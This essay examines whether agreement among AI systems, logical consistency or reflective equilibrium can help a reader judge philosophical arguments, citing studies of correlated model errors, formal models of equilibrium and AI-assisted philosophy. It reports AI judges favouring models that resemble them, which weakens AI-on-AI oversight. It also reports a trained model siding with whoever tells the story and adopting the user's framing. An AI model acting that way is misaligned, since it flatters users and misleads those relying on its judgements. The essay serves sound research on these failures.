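If agreement among philosophers gives a reader little help, she might ask AI systems instead. She can put the essay on objective morality to a hundred of them in an afternoon, and none has a reputation to defend. In July 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post in which the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog also proposes relying on agreement among AI systems. Human philosophers would first grade the systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve them. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Developers would do this with several different systems, and people could trust the answers on which the systems converged.

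Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AI systems were finding the truth, we should expect them to converge. But AI systems, like philosophers, can also converge because they share a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog partly allows for this by treating similar answers as evidence when they come from "very different approaches". The proposal therefore depends on how much the AI systems' approaches differ.

### The effective number of judges

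Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent judges. Survey statisticians have a formula for judges who are not independent. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let r be the correlation between two judges' scores over many questions. If every score has variance v and every pair of judges has the same r, the average score of n judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of judges:

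m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, ten systems count as 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as about 3.3. However many systems we add, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 3.33.

The effective number measures how much noise averaging removes, so it does not directly measure how often the majority is right. Suppose 101 systems all repeat one shared source on 30% of questions and judge the rest independently. The source is right 60% of the time, and so is each system when judging independently. The correlation between any two systems is then 0.3. The majority is right about 98% of the time on the independent questions and 60% of the time on the others, or about 87% overall. A majority of three independent judges of the same ability would be right only 65% of the time. But 101 independent systems would almost never be unanimous, so nearly every unanimous verdict comes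 from the shared source and has only a 60% chance of being right. In this example, a large but not unanimous majority is more reliable than a unanimous vote.

The formula also requires a value for r, which nobody can calculate for questions about free will without knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers have to measure r on questions with known answers and guess how far the result applies to questions about free will.

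### Measurements of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most with more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are tempting and people would often choose the same ones. More worryingly, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

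Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. The measure is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Among 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to models of about the same accuracy from other developers. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models that resembled them, even after a correction for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better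 on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. In the first two tasks below, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third they chose the better of two explanations, and in the fourth the better of two replies. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of the majority if the same judges had voted independently.

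| Task | Effective judges (of 9) | Majority vote | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Replies (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task the average correlation was 0.39, so no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. They were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63% of the time.

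For the first three tasks, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The annotators often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the MNLI pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7.

Newer work on law has found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but a reader without the answer key could not have told which one.

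Marking arguments is closer to what the reader of a philosophical essay needs. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) studied how six models from three companies marked replies in AI debates for informativeness, support, relevance and clarity. The scores of the two Anthropic models had an average correlation of 0.84, and those of two OpenAI models 0.77. They conclude that similarity between models from the same company explains part of the agreement. High correlations could also mean that all the models recognise good replies, but the models' consensus did not reliably match the official human marks. In one exchange, the debating system was supposed to argue against an opponent who had argued that the Earth is round, but it fluently agreed. The human annotators failed this reply on all four criteria, while all six models passed it on all four.

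For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method that estimates when a panel's members are likely to share errors and sends those cases to be checked against sources. Conceptual questions have no such sources, so a philosopher who distrusts the panel has to examine the argument itself.

### Why AI systems share philosophical opinions

Language models are mostly trained on the same books, encyclopaedia entries and lecture notes. A standard objection to a theory may appear in hundreds of these texts and a good reply to it in only one. Because philosophers have repeated the objection so often, many models could agree that it succeeds.

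Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters like answers that sound balanced and humane, models from different companies will learn to give such answers, whether or not the balanced view is right. Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This fits the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the rest of the training.

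A model can also pick up opinions from another model if its developer trains it on that model's outputs. Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training to make AI research more correlated than human research.

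Company rules matter most on contested topics. If several companies train their models not to take sides on abortion, the models will agree that reasonable people differ, but their agreement is evidence only of what the companies want. Rules can also make models disagree. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which Western models described figures associated with liberal values more favourably, while Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability. Either the rules or the training texts could explain this. Different branding is a poor guide to whether models' answers differ. xAI promotes its model Grok as an alternative to "woke" competitors, but PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok's answers on contested claims were close to those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini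 and DeepSeek.

### How models answer the PhilPapers questions

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, gave the questions from the 2020 PhilPapers survey to a range of AI models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other where philosophers are divided. Their answers sometimes differed from the most popular ones among philosophers. For example, they favoured veganism or vegetarianism over eating meat, and treated reasons as more fundamental than value. Freeborn finds that their views resemble those of "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that prize probabilistic reasoning and evidence about how to do the most good.

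An informal test gave a similar result. *The AIs seem like EAs*, a forum post, asked ten models where they would donate if they had money to give away. Five brought up effective-altruist principles unprompted, and two more drew on the movement's ideas or organisations. The other three did neither, but all ranked effective global health programmes first or second.

Models may have learnt their opinions from rationalists and effective altruists, who write a great deal online, so these departures from the profession need not be a sign of independent thought. Where models do match the philosophical majority, the match adds little to the survey, because the models learnt from what those philosophers wrote. Freeborn also warns against calling the answers beliefs, since models often play a role that the prompt suggests and can change their answers under pressure. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers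 2020 survey*, another forum post, asked five models how they would answer "if you had opinions", which may encourage them to invent some.

Models that agree in a survey may still act differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals how frontier AI models diverge on ethical dilemmas* describes Philosophy Bench, which puts models from four companies through 100 everyday scenarios, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. This is real disagreement, but it may only reflect what each company wants its product to do. The benchmark scores responses by a majority vote of three AI models, so its results depend on how independent those three are.

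### Agreement on conclusions and on reasons

Two AI systems might agree that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five people, but for different reasons. One might object that pushing him uses him as a mere means, and the other that people would live in fear if such killings were allowed. If nobody could ever find out about the killing, only the first objection would still apply, and the systems might disagree. Comparing only their verdicts on the original case would miss this difference.

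When two AI systems reach the same conclusion for different reasons, their agreement can be stronger evidence for it, as when two witnesses saw the same event from different streets. This holds only if each system used its reasons to reach the conclusion. Both may instead have absorbed the popular intuition about the footbridge case and then found a respectable argument for it, in which case the arguments add no evidence beyond the intuition. If the two sets of reasons contradict each other, at least one system has a false premise and, if the conclusion is true, reached it by luck.

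Asking models to reason before they answer does not make them more independent. When Kohli had the nine judges do this, the average correlation between them rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.9. Apparently the models also made the same mistakes in their reasoning.

Agreement about reasons can still be useful when the conclusions differ. Suppose twenty systems are divided over an essay's thesis, but nearly all point to the same gap between its third and fourth premises. Their agreement about the gap is no more independent than agreement about the thesis would be, but it directs the reader to a step she can examine herself. One system may serve this purpose as well as twenty, because she can check for the gap even if only one mentions it.

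### Making the judges more independent

The simplest remedies do very little. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and adding randomness left Kohli's effective number at about 2.2. Using only the best judge from each company lowered it to 1.9, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority on another. Goel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that even a different internal architecture might not make models diverse enough.

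Another idea is to have one model play many philosophers. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them to answer the PhilPapers questions as those people would. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. The models also relied on stereotypes. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the gap averaged 69 points in the models' answers. Training one model on real philosophers' answers made its answers vary less, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers. The comparison is imperfect because the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions and the models answered more, and because it tests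 imitation rather than the models' own judgement. But creating independent judges by assigning personas requires at least as much variety as real philosophers have, and these models produced less.

In the debate study by Miyaguchi and Johnston, judges built on a small Llama model had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with the leading models. They were also only weakly correlated with each other (0.15 to 0.29), although they all used the same model with different instructions. This suggests that their disagreement with the leading models came from noise rather than a different point of view. The low correlation of weaker models helps only if they still judge better than chance.

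Mixing models in a discussion can produce more varied ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups built from one model with groups built from three. Where some members had more authority than others, mixing raised the diversity of ideas by 34% in one arrangement and 15% in another. When members had equal authority, it made no real difference (−4%). Mixing may help a group find objections, but a group with more varied ideas can still make the same mistakes when judging them.

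Deeper changes would alter what the systems learn. The political differences between Western and Chinese models suggest that training in different places can change opinions, though models that disagree about politics could still share errors about consciousness. A developer could also remove the literature on a question from the training data. If a model trained without Gettier's cases or any discussion of them produced a counterexample of the same kind, its agreement with epistemologists would be much better evidence than that of a model trained on thousands of papers on the subject. The removal would have to be thorough, because philosophical arguments also appear in textbooks, novels and online discussions, and it might make the model worse at philosophy. Goel and colleagues say that making models less similar without harming their abilities is an open problem.

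Bentham's Bulldog also discusses a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to build AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to reasoning. One system might trust judgements about particular cases, while another trusts simple general principles. If both concluded that we have strong duties to future generations, their agreement would be more impressive than agreement between two systems that reason alike. The differences would probably have to come from training, since rewording prompts and assigning personas change so little.

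Systems that use different methods may still agree because they start from the same intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, leaving a system with the wrong starting points in error. Giving the systems different intuitions would remove this common cause of agreement, but some would then have intuitions that their designers think are wrong. If those systems disagreed with the others, the designers would have to decide whether to believe them.

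## Consistency and reflective equilibrium

If AI systems share their intuitions, a reader learns little by comparing them. She can instead check whether the parts of one body of views, such as the essay on morality, fit together. She needs no panel of judges or answer key to do this. But "fit together" can mean at least three things.

A set of claims is logically consistent if they could all be true at once. If an essay's claims contradict each other, then whatever the truth about ethics, at least one of them is false, though the reader does not know which. Consistency alone is very weak evidence that claims are true, because almost any collection of unrelated falsehoods is consistent.

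Coherence requires claims to support each other. On C. I. Lewis's definition, a set of claims is coherent if each is more probable given the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the others, but each is more likely given the other two.

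Reflective equilibrium is a state that people reach by adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Beisbart and Brun (2024) explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and that John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. Goodman thought that we test rules by the inferences they allow and inferences by the rules, and that when the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep.

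### A surgeon and five patients

Suppose someone wants to know whether it is always right to maximise welfare. She begins with what Rawls calls considered judgements, which she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls would also let her discard judgements she holds hesitantly. She is left with three:

- A doctor who can save either one patient or five with the last of a drug should save the five.
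- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.
- A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others.

The principle "always maximise welfare" explains the judgements about the drug and the trolley but seems to conflict with the one about the surgeon. She might reply that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons did this, so the killing would not maximise welfare. To check whether this is her real objection, she imagines that nobody could find out. If she still thinks the surgeon acts wrongly, she has a conflict to resolve.

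Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four responses to such a conflict. She can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how far she lets cases deviate from it. Suppose she changes the principle to "maximise welfare, but never by killing". This rules out the surgeon's act, but it also rules out diverting the trolley, so she narrows the exception to killing someone as a means of saving others. The surgeon needs the patient's organs, whereas the bystander's plan would work just as well if the other track were empty. The new principle fits all three judgements.

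Then she looks for cases she has not considered. In one from Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will kill them unless it hits the one person and stops. Her principle now forbids diverting the trolley, but many people think the extra stretch of track makes no moral difference. If she agrees, she has to change the principle again or, if she trusts the principle more, give up her judgement about the loop. She is in reflective equilibrium when no remaining conflict gives her a reason to change anything, though a new case could always disturb it.

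The procedure so far would also allow a utilitarian to begin with the same three judgements and reach a different conclusion. He could keep the original principle and give up the judgement about the surgeon, explaining it as a reaction that serves people well in real hospitals, where such killings would be disastrous.

### Wide reflective equilibrium

Following Rawls, Norman Daniels argued that people should do more than fit principles to their judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories, such as theories about psychology or what a person is. For example, Peter Singer argues that our reluctance to push a man off a footbridge is an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range. Someone who accepts this explanation may come to distrust her judgement about the surgeon too.

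Daniels adds an independence constraint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. A background theory strengthens a principle only if the theory has support apart from the judgements the principle already fits. Suppose our deliberator appeals to a theory that one person's gain can never compensate for another's loss to defend her ban on killing as a means. If she accepts the theory only because she judges that the surgeon may not kill, she has counted one judgement twice. The constraint is useful for checking a long AI-written essay, which may seem to offer five independent supports for its thesis when all five rest on the same intuition.

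Singer calls the wide method "close to vacuous", because its defenders can absorb any criticism by adding it to the considerations they weigh. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this but replies that the method does forbid anyone to declare in advance that one class of judgements is beyond question or that another doesn't count. That seems a sensible rule for conducting an inquiry, but it makes a poor test. Rawls himself doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, so a reader can never confirm that an essay has passed.

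### A formal model

"Fit" is also vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, replaced it with a score that a computer can calculate. Their model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, connected by a fixed list of valid arguments. An agent has commitments C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Her initial commitments are C₀. The score is

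Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A·A(C, T) + α_S·S(T) + α_F·F(C | C₀),

where the three weights sum to 1. Account, A, is higher the more closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity, S, rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. Faithfulness, F, falls when the agent drops or denies an initial commitment, but not when she adds new ones. Each measure has the form 1 − x², where x is the size of the shortfall, so small misfits cost little and large ones cost a lot.

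The agent picks the best theory for her commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither step changes anything. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

Freivogel (2023) gives a small example in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* An agent at first accepts that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push the man off the bridge. She can adopt the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies her judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts her judgement about the bystander. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the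 principle and gives up the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley.

This outcome scores 0.994 by the model's formulas. Keeping all three judgements as separate principles, and accepting what they imply, would score only 0.913. That option would outscore the single principle only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. So whether the method preserves or overrides our intuitions depends on the weights, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set them.

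The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score. When Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points on a topic with seven sentences, 95% of the end points had the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria. But the best end point was not always unique. In one example, the initial commitments fitted two incompatible principles equally well, and the model selected one at random.

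Freivogel measured how common this is, using thousands of randomly generated topics. Of 13,621 starting positions that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. Among 2,444 pairs of agents who started from different commitments and each had a single end point, only 648 (27%) reached the same one. The process still raised the share of pairs with compatible views from 7% to 31%. But when Freivogel tried every possible starting position on 30 topics, every sentence on every topic belonged to some equilibrium, and its negation belonged to another. So if two essays in equilibrium defend opposite conclusions, the reader needs a reason to prefer one essay's starting points.

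Baumgaertner and Lassiter found even less convergence in a model whose agents meet cases one at a time. Ten agents usually reached close to ten different equilibria unless they had a great deal in common. Agents could diverge even with the same initial principle and the same intuitions, because they resolved conflicts differently. More intuitions drove them further apart, since each intuition was another chance to respond differently.

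### Coherent but false

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that someone using reflective equilibrium could start from the considered judgement that morality requires killing at random. She could follow the method perfectly and end with a coherent defence of random killing. More generally, coherence doesn't guarantee truth, since two novels can each be coherent and still contradict each other.

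Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium would expose her to every argument against her view. If she still holds it after that because nothing could change her mind, she is like a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad conclusions are not the fault of scientific method. Scanlon adds that someone can search conscientiously for equilibrium without her conclusions being justified. This defence of the method is reasonable, but it implies that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a conclusion.

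Another reply requires more than coherence. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, hold that some of a person's commitments must also have credibility of their own. *Understanding* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, likewise holds that evidence must tie an account to the world, and that a merely coherent account is "a delusion". This seems right, but in ethics the evidence consists largely of considered judgements, and nobody has measured how reliable those are.

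### When coherence raises the chance of truth

Probability theory shows why some independent credibility is necessary. Suppose n equally reliable sources independently report one claim each. Let aᵢ be the probability, before they report, that exactly i of the n claims are false. Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. In their 2003 book on Bayesian epistemology, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the probability that every claim is true, given all the reports, is

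P = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

If x is 1, the sources are no more likely to report truths than falsehoods. The denominator is then 1, so P equals a₀, and the reports do not change the probability that all the claims are true, however well they fit together. If x is less than 1, the reports raise that probability.

One might still hope that, of two sets of claims that start out equally probable, the more coherent always ends up more probable. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this. Here are two possible sets of three claims:

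| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | P if x = 0.1 | P if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 62% | 17% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Set B is more likely to be true than set A if the sources are good, but less likely if they are poor. The relations among the claims are the same in the last two columns, so no ranking based on those relations alone can be right in both. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). Even if the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, no measure that distinguishes degrees of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

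Coherence among independent and fairly reliable sources can still be good evidence. But one person's moral judgements are not much like independent sources, since the same upbringing may have produced all of them. Reflective equilibrium makes them even less independent, because the person changes some judgements to match the rest. Coherence that was there before these changes is better evidence than coherence the changes produced. A reader should therefore ask how many of the judgements behind a theory fitted it from the start.

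### What computers can check

Computers are most useful for the narrowest of these tests, logical consistency. In 1970 Kurt Gödel wrote axioms about "positive" properties, intending to use them to prove that God exists. When Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the axioms to automated theorem provers, the prover LEO-II derived a contradiction that commentators had apparently missed.

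Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings all the thing's other properties with it, but he forgot to require that the thing have the essence itself. Nothing can have an impossible property, such as being different from itself, so it is trivially true that anything with that property would have every other property. The impossible property is therefore an essence of everything under Gödel's definition. He also defined a thing as necessarily existing only if each of its essences must belong to something. Since nothing can have the impossible property, nothing can necessarily exist in this sense, but the axioms also imply that something could.

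Dana Scott's version of the argument includes the missing requirement, and the computer confirmed that its axioms are consistent. It also confirmed that the axioms imply every truth is necessarily true, which most philosophers find incredible. A theist and an atheist can accept all these results and still disagree about God, because they can disagree about premises, such as whether necessary existence is a positive property.

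The translation into logic is also open to dispute. Consider the argument that it is wrong to use people, that a passenger uses the bus driver, and that the passenger therefore acts wrongly. If the person who formalises it writes the same symbol for both uses of "use", a computer will confirm that the conclusion follows, because it cannot detect that the word has changed its meaning. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) treats translation as a search for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher formalises an argument, a proof assistant tests whether it is valid, consistent and free of circularity, and the philosopher revises the formalisation in response. This can uncover a hidden premise, but it can also produce a valid argument that the original author never made.

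Pensatura, a prototype by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, aims to do such work on a large scale. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes its ambition as "philosophy on demand", starting with questions about AI research. The system coordinates AI tasks that examine sources, build arguments and look for objections. It records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and objections can target that claim separately. It also distinguishes what an author argued from later improvements, which should make errors of translation easier to find. It uses Lean for formalised arguments, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

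One of Clay's examples is a laboratory deciding how much authority to give an AI research system that helped design its own evaluations. Lean might confirm that certain premises about risk and responsibility imply that the laboratory should limit the system's authority. The difficult philosophical question is whether those premises are true, and producing more valid arguments doesn't answer it. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success.

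### Training a model to argue well

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent, hoping that its judgement will improve too. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using a small language model, Gemma-4 4B. They reasoned that rewarding a model for good moral arguments might make it a better moral judge.

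A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and translated each into logic. A solver then checked that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 passed. A smaller model argued each one from five ethical perspectives, such as Kant's and utilitarianism, writing eight answers from each. It then judged its own answers by comparing every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won most often.

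The judge reached a stable verdict on about two-thirds of 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. In those cases, it agreed with the human preference 78.5% of the time.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect answers to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
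| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Preference changes when two human arguments swap places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

The trained model was much more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. Its answers contained more "must" and "should" and less "because". But it was easier to sway with a loaded description of a problem, no less inclined to take the narrator's side, and slightly worse at interpreting fables. Its consistency also did not carry over to judging other people's arguments, where its preferences depended on the order of the arguments more often than before.

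De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will take its premises from the user's message because that is the most convenient source. Showing the untrained model four worked examples had a similar but stronger effect. Its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. Two further training runs, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, improved consistency by about the same amount, but the model sided with the narrator more often.

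The evidence comes from one small model, with a single run of each kind, and no people rated its moral arguments. The models themselves scored the acceptance of framing. A larger model's scores also showed a rise in acceptance, but put it at 54% of the original answers rather than 5%, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The fable benchmark accepts only one moral per fable, which a thoughtful reader might dispute.

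A model that sides with whoever tells the story is inconsistent. If a husband and a wife each describe the same quarrel and the model judges each of them to be right, its two verdicts contradict each other. Swapping the order of the answer options would not reveal this. Retelling the dispute from the other side is a better consistency test, although a model that always sided with the husband would still pass it.

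## Whether checking an argument is easier than producing one

A consistent essay can still have false premises, so the reader has to examine the argument herself. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced. Many who can't write jokes, for example, can tell when one is funny. So perhaps the reader can judge a philosophical argument even if she couldn't have written it.

Mathematics is the clearest case in which checking an argument is easier than producing one. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted assumptions to a theorem, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a rule. Suppose a proof has ten steps, with twenty possible moves at each. Someone searching blindly for it might have to try about ten trillion chains, but would only have to read ten steps to check it. Mathematicians use insight to avoid most of this search, and they leave out steps that their colleagues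 can fill in. But once an author has written out every step, a computer can check the proof mechanically.

As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check solutions can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between the two tasks is how much searching production takes. If the check is exact, any candidate that passes is correct. If it is only a rough judgement of quality, as in philosophy, choosing the candidates that score highest raises the expected quality of what is chosen but doesn't guarantee that any of it is right.

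Checking also seems easier than solving for language models, at least in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted hard open-ended problems and then graded their own solutions step by step. Measured against human grading, each model generally graded a larger share of steps accurately than it had got right when solving. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models were better at producing answers than at verifying them, and treats the reason as an open question.

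### What the reader has to check

Suppose the essay on morality argues as follows:

1. If moral claims were objectively true or false, well-informed people would agree about them.
2. Well-informed people do not agree about them.
3. So moral claims are not objectively true or false.

Validity is the easiest thing to check. The conclusion follows from the premises by form alone, so the reader needs only these three lines. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports that leading models also do well at recognising what follows from what, but do much worse at translating sentences into logical form and at constructing situations in which an invalid argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false.

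Checking the premises takes more knowledge. Historians disagree about whether Richard III had his nephews murdered, although he either did or didn't, so disagreement among well-informed people seems compatible with an objective answer. The author could reply that the historians would agree if they knew all the relevant facts, but that rescues the first premise by changing what "well-informed" means. The second premise is plausible if it is about educated people today, but nobody has observed people who know every relevant fact. No single meaning of "well-informed" makes both premises plausible. The shift in meaning is easy to see when the premises are next to each other, but harder to see in a long essay, where they may be ten pages apart.

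The hardest part is noticing what the essay leaves out. Well-informed philosophers disagree about the first premise too. If disagreement counts against objective truth in ethics, the author has to explain why it doesn't also count against the objective truth of her premise. A reader who doesn't know the debate has to think of this problem herself, because nothing in the three lines points to it.

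The analogy with mathematics fails here because a fully written-out proof contains everything needed to check it, while a philosophical argument does not contain the best objection to it. Readers have to look for objections themselves, which means producing philosophy as well as checking it. If they find a good one, it can show that the argument fails, but finding none doesn't show that the argument succeeds.

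*The Counterexample Game* (2026) separates these two tasks. It starts with a simple definition, such as that to lie is to say something you don't believe. One model looks for a case the definition gets wrong, such as an actor on stage, who says many things she doesn't believe but isn't lying. Another model revises the definition without merely listing exceptions. Almost anyone can recognize the actor as a counterexample, but only after somebody has thought of her.

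Nobody can tell whether an argument's premises give its conclusion enough support without some idea of what there is to be said on the other side. Lists of criteria tend to hide this difficulty. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues told the model that judged moral arguments to ask whether the premises are worthy of belief, bear on the conclusion and give it enough support. They classed all three checks as local, including the check for enough support.

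Exams avoid the problem by listing the possible answers, so the candidate doesn't have to search for them. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, asks which of several statements an argument assumes, or which would refute it if true. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a perfect result by a language model. This is strong evidence that the model can recognise a relevant consideration when the exam supplies one, but the reader of the essay has to find relevant considerations without a list.

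### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The reader's difficulty is part of a wider problem in evaluating research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise measure has improved, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. The third kind, conceptual research, includes philosophy, thinking about the distant future and some political debate. People evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing, and they never see the answer afterwards, or not in time.

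The division does not depend on how much conceptual skill the work requires. Einstein needed a great deal of this skill to develop the theory of relativity, but Carlsmith does not count that work as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Carlsmith thinks human evaluation is weakest in conceptual research because evaluators there have no experiments or formal methods to rely on, and their record is poor. Disagreement in philosophy and politics is more widespread than in the sciences and harder to resolve. He accepts that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, but he thinks their disagreement about quality is still a reason for pessimism.

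Philosophy may be the hardest case within conceptual research. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith observes that people who forecast the distant future can practise on shorter forecasts and find out how they did, but people working on ethics never get such feedback.

One of Carlsmith's suggestions would at least measure how well readers check arguments. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI systems help those people spot more. Because the researchers would know where they had put the mistakes, they could count how many of them readers found. Readers who learn to find planted mistakes might still miss the kind that competent philosophers make by accident.

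### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and calls the plan for successive generations of AI systems to grade each other an escalating ladder. The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. For example, someone can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is very good without being able to write like him. If the same is true of AI systems, human philosophers could pick out systems slightly better than themselves, those systems could pick out slightly better ones, and so on.

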